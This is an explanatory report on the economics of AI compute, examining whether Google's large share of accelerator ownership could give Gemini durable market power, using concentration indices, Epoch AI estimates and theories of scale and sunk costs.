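# Does concentrated computing power give frontier AI developers lasting market power? The case of Google and Gemini

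## What are compute, concentration and market power?

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the best available, need enormous amounts of it, and a handful of firms own most of what exists. Google owns the largest share. It also designs its own chips, trains the Gemini models, reaches billions of people through products such as Search and Android, and rents computing capacity to companies that compete with Gemini. Economists and competition authorities disagree about whether owning so much compute could let Google, or a small group of firms like it, charge high prices for years without much fear of rivals, or whether the expensive hardware would give them only a temporary lead or none at all.

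*Computational Power and AI*, by Vipra and Myers West, notes that "compute" can mean the number of calculations a task takes, the chips alone, or a whole stack of chips, software, cabling and cooling. For questions about competition, the useful meaning is capacity, because a firm can own it, rent it out or withhold it.

### The stages of supply

**Chip design.** AI models need a very large number of simple calculations done at once, and an accelerator is a chip built for that. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for video games. Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI and gross margins above 70%, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a background paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Part of Nvidia's strength comes from software, because most AI programmers write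 for CUDA, its programming environment, which works with Nvidia's chips. Google's accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), is more specialised for AI arithmetic than a GPU. Designing a new chip takes thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the leading designers release a new one every year or two.

**Chip manufacture.** Nvidia and Google design chips but pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. For accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Foundries in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Accelerators also need fast memory, and the Korean firm SK Hynix supplies over half of it. A company that designs its own accelerator therefore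 avoids paying Nvidia's margin but still has to wait for production capacity at TSMC.

**Data centres and power.** Thousands of accelerators have to work together in one building, which needs networking, cooling and a continuous supply of electricity. Operators commonly state a data centre's size in megawatts, and the UK's competition authority found that energy is the largest running cost. Chips, buildings and power equipment are capital spending, so the owner pays for them before any customer has paid for a model.

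**Cloud rental.** Companies that own compute can use it themselves or rent it to others. The OECD estimates that the three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, together hold over 60% of the world market. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which all own data centres on a vast scale, are usually called hyperscalers. Smaller providers can still sign very large contracts. Oracle, for example, agreed to supply OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with $300 billion of computing power.

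**Training and inference.** Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. Developers measure and price inference in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Both run on similar hardware, but a training run costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every question.

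**Distribution.** A developer earns nothing from a model until it reaches users, through a chatbot app, a search engine, a phone, an office program or a cloud provider's catalogue. Established technology companies control most of the prominent channels, according to *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre.

### Which companies do what

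Eight companies matter most for what follows. None of them manufactures accelerators at scale.

| Company | Accelerators | Data centres and rental | Models | Main routes to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs; also buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns; rents out through Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Gemini app, Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | Designs some; buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns; rents out through Azure | Its own; also sells other developers' | Windows, office software, Azure |
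| Amazon | Designs Trainium; buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns; rents out through AWS | Its own; also sells other developers' | AWS, shopping and home devices |
| Meta | Designs some; buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns, mainly for its own services | Its own | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Nvidia | Designs the leading GPUs | Invests in rental firms such as CoreWeave | Publishes some | Mostly through other companies |
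| SpaceX/xAI | Buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns; rents some to Anthropic | Grok | Grok app, the social network X |
| OpenAI | Buys or rents; has a supply deal with AMD | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and others | GPT | ChatGPT, sales to developers |
| Anthropic | Rents TPUs, Trainium and GPUs | Rents; has begun leasing its own sites | Claude | Claude app, the three big clouds |

A firm is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of supply. Google is the clearest case. Corrigan describes its AI supply chain as effectively self-contained, which keeps development costs down and leaves other firms little leverage over it, though this description leaves out TSMC. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divide the industry into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications.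 They find that the big listed American AI companies have become more integrated, each working in about two of these layers in the early 2000s and three or four now. Integration can cut costs, because the firm does not pay a supplier's profit margin and can fit each stage to the next. It also gives the firm a reason to treat rivals badly when they are its customers, a practice competition lawyers call foreclosure.

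OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier in models but own little of the hardware that runs them. OpenAI's position was weakest in January 2023, when it took $10 billion in cash and computing credits from Microsoft and accepted Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. It has since added other suppliers. Anthropic spreads its purchases more widely, training and running Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, which *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) identifies as the owner of xAI. Buying from several suppliers so that none is indispensable is called multi-sourcing. To make this work, Anthropic spent years building software that decides which job runs on which chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, but they also own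 stakes in the company, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first. Partly for that reason, it has started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases data centres that outside partners provide and manage.

Gemini is Google's family of AI models, and also the name of the chatbot app that runs on them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops the models, and its *Gemini* product page lists versions for images, audio and robots alongside the general models. The current generation is Gemini 4. Its Argon model went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers can use Argon in the Gemini app and in the AI Mode of Google Search, and *Gemini 4 Argon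 is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that both require a paid subscription. A different model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, has run inside Search since November, according to *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Diaz, 2026). Many people therefore use Gemini when they search on Google, without having chosen an AI product.

### Market share, concentration and market power

A firm's market share is its percentage of a market's sales, or of some other quantity such as chips owned. A market's concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of it. Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above cost, or quality below what competition would force, without losing too many customers. People often infer market power from market share alone, and many arguments about AI go wrong this way.

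The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market. Suppose three firms have 50%, 30% and 20%:

HHI = 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition agencies generally treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The lowest possible score for three firms is about 3,333, when all three are the same size, so every three-firm market is highly concentrated by this test.

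The HHI depends heavily on how the market is defined, as Macheel (2024) stresses in an explainer on the index. If the same three firms' shares are shares of compute owned, and the largest firm keeps all its compute for itself, the rental market contains only the other two. Their shares are then 60% and 40%, and the HHI rises to 5,200. Google, for example, owns more AI compute than anyone, yet Corrigan gives it only 11% of the cloud market in early 2024, behind Amazon at 31% and Microsoft at 24%. These figures are consistent because Google uses much of its compute itself, and the cloud market includes ordinary storage and databases that have little to do with AI.

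For market power the textbook measure is the Lerner index:

L = (price − marginal cost) / price

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and the extra computing costs it $6, then L = (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. If a firm has to sell at marginal cost, L is zero. The index can also reflect some losses of quality. If the developer switches to a weaker model that costs $4 to run without telling customers, and still charges $10, L rises to 0.6.

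One standard model ties the two measures together. In Cournot competition, firms selling identical products each decide how much to supply, and the price settles where buyers take all of it. Each firm's Lerner index then equals its market share divided by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%. Averaging across firms, weighted by share, gives

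average L = HHI / elasticity

with shares written as fractions, so that 3,800 becomes 0.38. With an elasticity of 2, the three firms above would have an average Lerner index of 0.19.

The link between concentration and market power can disappear when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms sell identical products at equal cost, and each can serve the whole market. Each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to marginal cost. The Lerner index is then zero, even though the HHI is at least 5,000. In many real industries, limited capacity restores the Cournot result, because a firm gains nothing from a price cut if it cannot serve the customers it attracts. Concentrated ownership of AI accelerators is therefore more likely to keep prices up when accelerators are scarce. If they are plentiful, a few developers may be enough for fierce competition.

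Frontier models also fit the theory badly because training is a very large fixed cost, and Macheel notes that high fixed costs weaken the connection between the HHI and the Lerner index. A developer that priced tokens at the marginal cost of inference would never recover its training costs. It must therefore charge more than marginal cost to survive, and it can have a high Lerner index and still lose money. Outsiders also cannot calculate the index from company accounts. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, but a developer's compute spending covers both training future models and serving current customers, and only the cost of serving customers belongs in marginal cost.

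Prices can fall sharply even in a concentrated market. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market for AI models highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it. Yet its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. One would not expect such a fall if these firms had firm control over their prices, but it does not rule out market power, because costs may have fallen faster. If the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to $2 while the cost of producing them fell from $6 to $0.60, customers would be much better off, but the Lerner index would rise from 0.4 to 0.7.

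Market power may be brief. It is called durable dominance when it lasts for years because rivals neither enter nor grow enough to erode it. A market is contestable if rivals could easily enter or grow, and that threat alone can restrain a firm with a large share. Intense competition today is weak evidence that a market will stay contestable. Frost and colleagues cite research on innovative industries in which firms first compete for the whole market, then many leave and the survivors face less competition.

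### From owning compute to lasting dominance

The worry about Google rests on a chain of cause and effect:

1. Owning more compute gives a developer better models, or equally good models at lower cost.
2. Better or cheaper models bring in more customers.
3. A large base of customers lets the developer hold its prices above cost.
4. Rivals fail to compete those prices away, and the position persists.

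*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes much of this as a loop in which compute makes better models possible, the models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. If the loop is strong, a small early lead grows by itself.

Each step from compute to lasting market power can fail separately. Compute may not produce better models, because a company can use it for other products, rent it out or train badly. Google had more compute than anyone, yet Gemini 4 arrived after what Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, called a long gap at the top of its range. A better model may not win customers if people stay with the assistant they already know or the one their employer pays for. Winning customers may not bring pricing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions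 in compute*, points out that Anthropic's commitments to suppliers run for years, while its customers can leave at any time. Free users also add to the cost of inference. High prices may not last, because accelerators age quickly and a rival with new funding can buy the newer design.

If one link in the chain failed, Google could still gain market power in other ways. It could win users by building Gemini into Search, even if Gemini were only about as good as its rivals. It could also profit from renting out computing power, whichever developer had the best model. Marciniak notes that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or accelerator supplier, so customers can have a wide choice of products even when the infrastructure is concentrated. For example, a business that chooses Claude over Gemini may still be using Google's chips.

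## How much of the world's AI compute does Google own?

At the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. This estimate comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which announced a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Google had roughly 5 million H100-equivalents out of some 20 million worldwide, and TPUs made up about three quarters of its total. Epoch AI calculated that Google and the next four owners, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

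H100-equivalents allow chips of different designs to be added together, using Nvidia's 2022 H100 accelerator as the unit. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (simple, low-precision calculations) per second by the H100's. The result for the seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory, software and how fast data moves between chips. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training and less so for inference, where memory often limits speed. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

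### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each hyperscaler owns from chip sellers' revenue, because no hyperscaler publishes a list of its own. It divides each seller's revenue by its average chip price to get the number of chips sold, then allocates those chips among the buyers. For TPUs, the revenue figures come from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and supplies the finished product. Allocating them is easy because Google was the only owner until the end of 2025.

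Nvidia's sales are harder to divide by customer. In most quarters of 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it didn't give each company's share, so Epoch AI used outside analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Google bought 169,000. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated Google's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 9%.

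Capital spending provides a rough check on estimates of each company's Nvidia purchases. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending in 2025, while Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13%. The check is much weaker for Google, whose capital spending also pays for TPU data centres.

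There is a small correction for discounts as well. If buyers with half the market pay 10% less than everyone else, then the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to what the average price implies, is

(1 − 0.5 × 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.06

so their share of the chips is about 6% higher than their share of the revenue.

Because every input is uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible values, then reports the median and the range that holds 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Google's TPUs at 3.73 million H100-equivalents (3.07 to 4.55 million) and its Nvidia GPUs at 1.23 million (0.95 to 1.58 million). Google's total is 4.98 million (4.25 to 5.85 million). Microsoft is second with just under 3.5 million, so Google appears to lead even at the bottom of its range.

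The exact shares are less reliable, because this kind of range can't account for mistakes in the method. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed how many it had deployed. A month later, Epoch AI found that it had effectively double-counted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. Epoch AI first put the five hyperscalers' share at about two thirds and now puts it at 71%.

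Google's share of the world's AI compute probably grew during 2025, from about a fifth to a quarter. Its fleet grew 3.7-fold, from 1.36 million H100-equivalents to 4.98 million, while the world's stock roughly tripled.

The ownership figures stop there, but later shipments give some idea of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the capacity it had shipped in the second quarter. That equalled two fifths of the capacity Google had owned nine months earlier. Other buyers were expanding too. In the last quarter of 2025, TPUs made up about 22% of the new capacity shipped by the five main chip designers, according to figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity has since been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend held, the total for the third quarter of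 2026 was about 9 million H100-equivalents, and TPUs were again about 22% of it.

TPU shipments no longer match Google's purchases. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* notes that Broadcom now ships TPUs for Anthropic as well. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to get 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Google may therefore have expanded its AI compute very quickly without increasing its share of the world's total.

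### How concentrated is ownership?

Epoch AI's estimates are detailed enough to calculate a rough Herfindahl-Hirschman index of ownership. All figures below are rounded, and those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports on the same dataset.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
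|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.25% | 18 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 0.55 million | 2.75% | 8 |
| All others | 4.3 million | 21.5% | 0 to 90 |

The seven named owners contribute 1,270 points to the index. The other owners include dozens of small cloud companies, Chinese firms and projects backed by governments outside the United States. If all of them are tiny, they add almost nothing. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so the others would add at most 90 points, if they were five firms of its size and one much smaller firm. The index is therefore between about 1,270 and 1,360. Setting Google's fleet to the low or high end of its 90% range, with the other fleets unchanged, shifts the lower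 figure to about 1,180 or 1,380.

Compute ownership scores 1,270 on this index, about the same as a market of eight equal-sized firms. American competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800. On this measure, ownership is less concentrated than talk of a few giants controlling compute might suggest, though a quarter of the total is still a lot for one company to own.

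But the agencies' thresholds apply to markets, and the world's stock of accelerators is not a market. In competition law, a market is a set of products that customers would switch between if one became more expensive. Much of the compute in the table was never for sale. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, and Google keeps most of its capacity for itself. Other capacity is already under contract. For instance, SpaceX/xAI has rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. And a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips cannot quickly switch to idle TPUs.

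A narrower definition of the market can give a very different answer. A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators and can hardly collect them from dozens of small firms. If its realistic suppliers are the large owners with cloud businesses (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave), their fleets total 12.85 million H100-equivalents, Google's share rises to 39%, and the index is about 2,740, well into the highly concentrated range. This calculation includes capacity that the owners use themselves, so it probably overstates Google's weight as a supplier. A proper index would use the compute each company offers to outsiders, but none of them publishes that figure.

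### Who uses the compute?

Gemini's developers get only part of the compute Google owns. Some of Google's chips were not yet running at the end of 2025, because chips take weeks or months to install after delivery and recent deliveries made up a large part of the fast-growing stock. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the fleet was running, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 4.6 million. The estimate relies on an assumed installation delay, based partly on CoreWeave's experience.

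Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half also ran Gemini, since most businesses that use Gemini buy it through Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

Under the same assumptions, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents remain for other cloud work, mostly for outside customers, and 0.7 million for the rest of Google, which uses AI for tasks such as choosing advertisements and translating text.

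Only the half-and-half split comes from Google. The 35% and 57% are informed guesses, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but they have some support. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at roughly 40% of Google's compute. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reports an expense line that consists mainly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind's share of the working fleet could still be anywhere between a third and two thirds.

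Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares Google's compute with the compute available to four other developers. The estimates cover research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owned most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
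| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceX/xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX/xAI |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but the people building and running Gemini had about the same amount as OpenAI, perhaps slightly less. This matters for the claim that owning more compute produces better models, because at the end of 2025 Google had not turned its lead in ownership into a clear lead for Gemini. The concentration index among the five developers is about 2,220, compared with 2,000 for five firms of equal size, so none of them was far ahead of the rest.

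The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these power figures into chip counts using the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

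Anthropic's figure is less certain because it is based on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI allows for a larger error because OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was also only 42% of OpenAI's. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic pays less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year, but Epoch AI does not know whether either is the case.

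Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's running compute depends on how long new chips take to come into use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running if the delay is three months, and 12 million if it is six. The five would have used 38% of running compute in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as social-media feeds, image and video generation, and open-weight models.

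So rivals could still bid for a good deal of compute, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been bidding hard. Anthropic's computing capacity cost it nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calculates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. In May, Epoch AI considered what would happen if the two companies together began with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's stock tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year, passing 40% in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, since the chip industry may be unable to keep up and the money may run out first.

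Google could respond by moving compute from other uses to Gemini, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find new suppliers. Doing so would mean giving up rental income or weakening its advertising and search products, and Google cannot easily take back capacity it has promised to customers. Epoch AI mentions the strongest reason to do it anyway: in 2023, Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of their search business.

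### What Google still has to buy

The industries that supply Google are more concentrated than the ownership of compute. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped AI chips equivalent to 2.96 million H100s, 65.5% of the total that Voronoi counts. Google's TPUs came second with 976,000, followed by AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000. The concentration index for these five is about 4,820, nearly four times the figure for ownership. Without Google's and Amazon's chips, which only their designers owned at the time, Nvidia's share rises to 89%.

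Designing the TPU makes Google less dependent on Nvidia than its competitors are, but Nvidia GPUs still make up about a quarter of its compute. One reason is that many cloud customers want them. Another may be that Google has too few TPUs to fill its data centres, which is the view of an industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI, who believes that TPUs would suit Google better than the GPUs it buys in large numbers.

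The shortage begins further up the supply chain. An accelerator combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory, not logic dies, held back AI chip production in 2025. TSMC makes the dies and does much of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. Google therefore competes with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon for the same production slots, and a better TPU design does not create more of them.

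Broadcom is another supplier that Google shares with its rivals. It began production shipments of Google's TPU 8i in the summer of 2026, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that it also started shipping OpenAI's own chip. Broadcom has arranged financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is over ten times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

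All these chips also need power from a utility, delivered through a grid connection. No single company dominates electricity in the way TSMC dominates chip manufacture, and the shortages are local, but AI data centres use a very large amount of power. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million average American homes. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so much of this demand falls on American grids. When power arrives late, a company can own chips it cannot use. CoreWeave probably ended 2025 with GPUs that it could not switch on until new sites got power. Epoch AI's estimate of Google's working fleet does not separate missing power from ordinary installation time, so it is unknown how many of Google's chips were also waiting for power. Google has, in any case, looked for capacity outside its own data centres, and in 2026 it became a customer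 of SpaceX.

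## Why might more compute give a developer an advantage?

Google's lead in chips matters for competition only if compute gives a developer something that customers want and rivals cannot easily match. Economists have proposed several ways in which it might, but some of these would favour the developer with the most users, regardless of who owns the hardware.

### Economies of scale

Training is a fixed cost, so a developer with more users spends less on it per user. If F is the developer's yearly fixed cost, Q its number of users and c the cost of serving each user for a year, then

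average cost per user = F/Q + c

Suppose a developer has fixed costs of $5 billion a year and spends another $20 a year on each user. With 1 billion users, its average cost per user is $5 + $20 = $25. With 100 million users, it is $50 + $20 = $70. At a price of $30 a year, the larger developer earns $5 billion a year and the smaller one loses $4 billion. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, treat foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini) as a textbook case of such economies of scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says that the cost per user falls as the number of users grows.

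*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, uses the same logic to determine whether training a model is worthwhile. The margin on each unit of use, multiplied by total use, has to cover the cost of training. In the example, a developer with a $10 margin per user needs 500 million users to recover a training cost of $5 billion.

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In the example, a single developer could serve all 1.1 billion users for $27 billion a year. Two developers would together spend $32 billion, because each pays for its own model. Under this formula, one firm is always cheaper than several, however large the market.

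Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that what counts is the size of the saving, which depends on fixed costs relative to demand. If two developers have 1 billion users each and an average cost of $25 per user, merging them would cut that cost only to $22.50. A rival could overcome a 10% cost disadvantage by being better at something customers care about. Their real example is OpenAI, which in 2025 spent perhaps $1 billion to train a model and about $5 billion to serve its users, and had more than $13 billion in revenue. They also point out that a factory with low running costs loses its advantage once it is full. Likewise, a developer with no spare accelerators cannot take on another 100 million users at $20 each.

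But $1 billion is too low a figure for fixed costs. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, more than the revenue Goldstein and Salib quote. They reasonably attribute frontier developers' losses mainly to investment in research and growth, but a developer that stopped investing would soon fall behind the frontier. If F is $19 billion in the example, each of the two large developers has an average cost of $39, and a merger would cut it to $29.50. A rival would find that saving of about 24% much harder to overcome.

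Chips lower F/Q only indirectly, by letting a developer serve more users. Google's fleet does not lower F/Q unless many people use Gemini. Serving a billion people takes a great deal of compute, though, so a shortage of chips could keep a popular model from reaching the scale at which it becomes cheap.

### Economies of scope

A developer can also spread the cost of a model across several products. Korinek and Vipra note that the same model can edit text, plan holidays, check computer code and give health advice. Adapting it to a new use costs far less than training another model from scratch. If Google uses one $5 billion model in Search, in the Gemini app and in Google Cloud, it spends a third of what three specialised companies would spend on three such models.

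Google also benefits from economies of scope. When Gemini does not need an accelerator, Google can use it to select advertisements or rent it to a cloud customer. Buying too many chips is therefore less risky for Google than for a company that only develops models, which has fewer other uses for spare capacity.

But a developer can share a model among products it does not own. OpenAI's GPT-4 ran inside Microsoft's software as well as ChatGPT, and Korinek and Vipra report that users and businesses made more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT in about a year. A developer can spread the training cost through contracts to sell tokens to other companies. Economies of scope therefore favour general-purpose models over specialised ones, but they give Google much less of an advantage over OpenAI.

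### Why a larger market need not hold more firms

If the cost of entering a market is fixed, growth should make room for more competitors. The Cournot model of competition shows how many. Suppose customers spend a total of S, the elasticity of demand is 1, and N equal firms share the market. Each firm's sales are S/N, and its Lerner index is 1/N, so it keeps S/N² after paying its running costs. Firms enter until that profit only just covers the cost of entry, σ:

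S/N² = σ, so N = √(S/σ)

With an entry cost of $5 billion, a $45 billion market has room for three firms and a $180 billion market for six.

John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why the cost of competing can rise as a market grows. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Firms often choose how much to sink, for instance into research or advertising, because the spending makes customers willing to pay more. In a larger market, the same improvement in quality brings in more money, so every firm spends more to keep up. Economists call such costs endogenous, meaning that competition determines them.

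Ford and Stern (2011) work through a numerical example of Sutton's model in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. Firms start competing to improve quality when the market reaches a size of about 1,000, with room for about three firms. In a market ten times larger, the square-root formula would give ten firms, but solving Ford and Stern's equations gives 2.7 (the model allows fractions of a firm). The number never falls below about 2.6, however large the market becomes.

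Sutton's theory fits frontier AI fairly well. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, a yearly rate more than 15 times that estimate. If the cost of entry had stayed fixed, that growth should have allowed about four times as many developers to compete. Yet Goldstein and Salib count only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the frontier, with xAI as a possible fourth.

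Evidence from other industries also supports Sutton's theory. Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and Robinson and Chiang's *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (1996) found that data on advertising, research and concentration supported most of his predictions. However, the theory sets only a minimum level of concentration, and *The Biotechnology Sector*, which applies it to genetically modified crops, cautions against reading much into a correlation between research spending and concentration.

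Customers can still get a good deal in a market with few firms. In Ford and Stern's example, as the market grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the price rises by about 10% but quality roughly triples. Their result assumes free entry keeps profits at zero, so customers receive the gains from growth. It would be less reassuring if the surviving firms could keep new ones out.

The theory also depends on whether outspending rivals wins enough customers to pay for itself. Vahaly's review of Sutton's 1998 book on technology describes a parameter, alpha, that compares a new entrant's potential profit with what existing firms already spend on research. Alpha is low if rivals can copy an expensive model cheaply within months, or if most customers do not need the best model. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) predicts that a minority of customers will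 pay luxury prices for frontier models, while cheap open-weight models handle routine work. In that case, a large budget would win only the premium segment.

### How much does extra compute improve a model?

In Sutton's model, the number of surviving firms depends on how fast cost rises with quality. In Ford and Stern's example, cost rises roughly with the square of quality. If it rose with the tenth power, nearly seven firms could survive in the largest markets. For AI, research on scaling laws is the best guide to how fast cost rises.

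A scaling law relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. The usual measure of error is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. In its simplest form the law is

loss = k × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, k is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how quickly loss falls. (This α has nothing to do with Sutton's alpha.) Because the law is a power law, each doubling of compute cuts loss by the same percentage, so each further improvement of a given size costs more than the last.

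| Exponent | Loss after doubling compute | Loss after a tenfold increase | Compute needed to halve loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% lower | 11% lower | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 6.7% lower | 21% lower | about 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | 9.9% lower | 29% lower | about 100 times |

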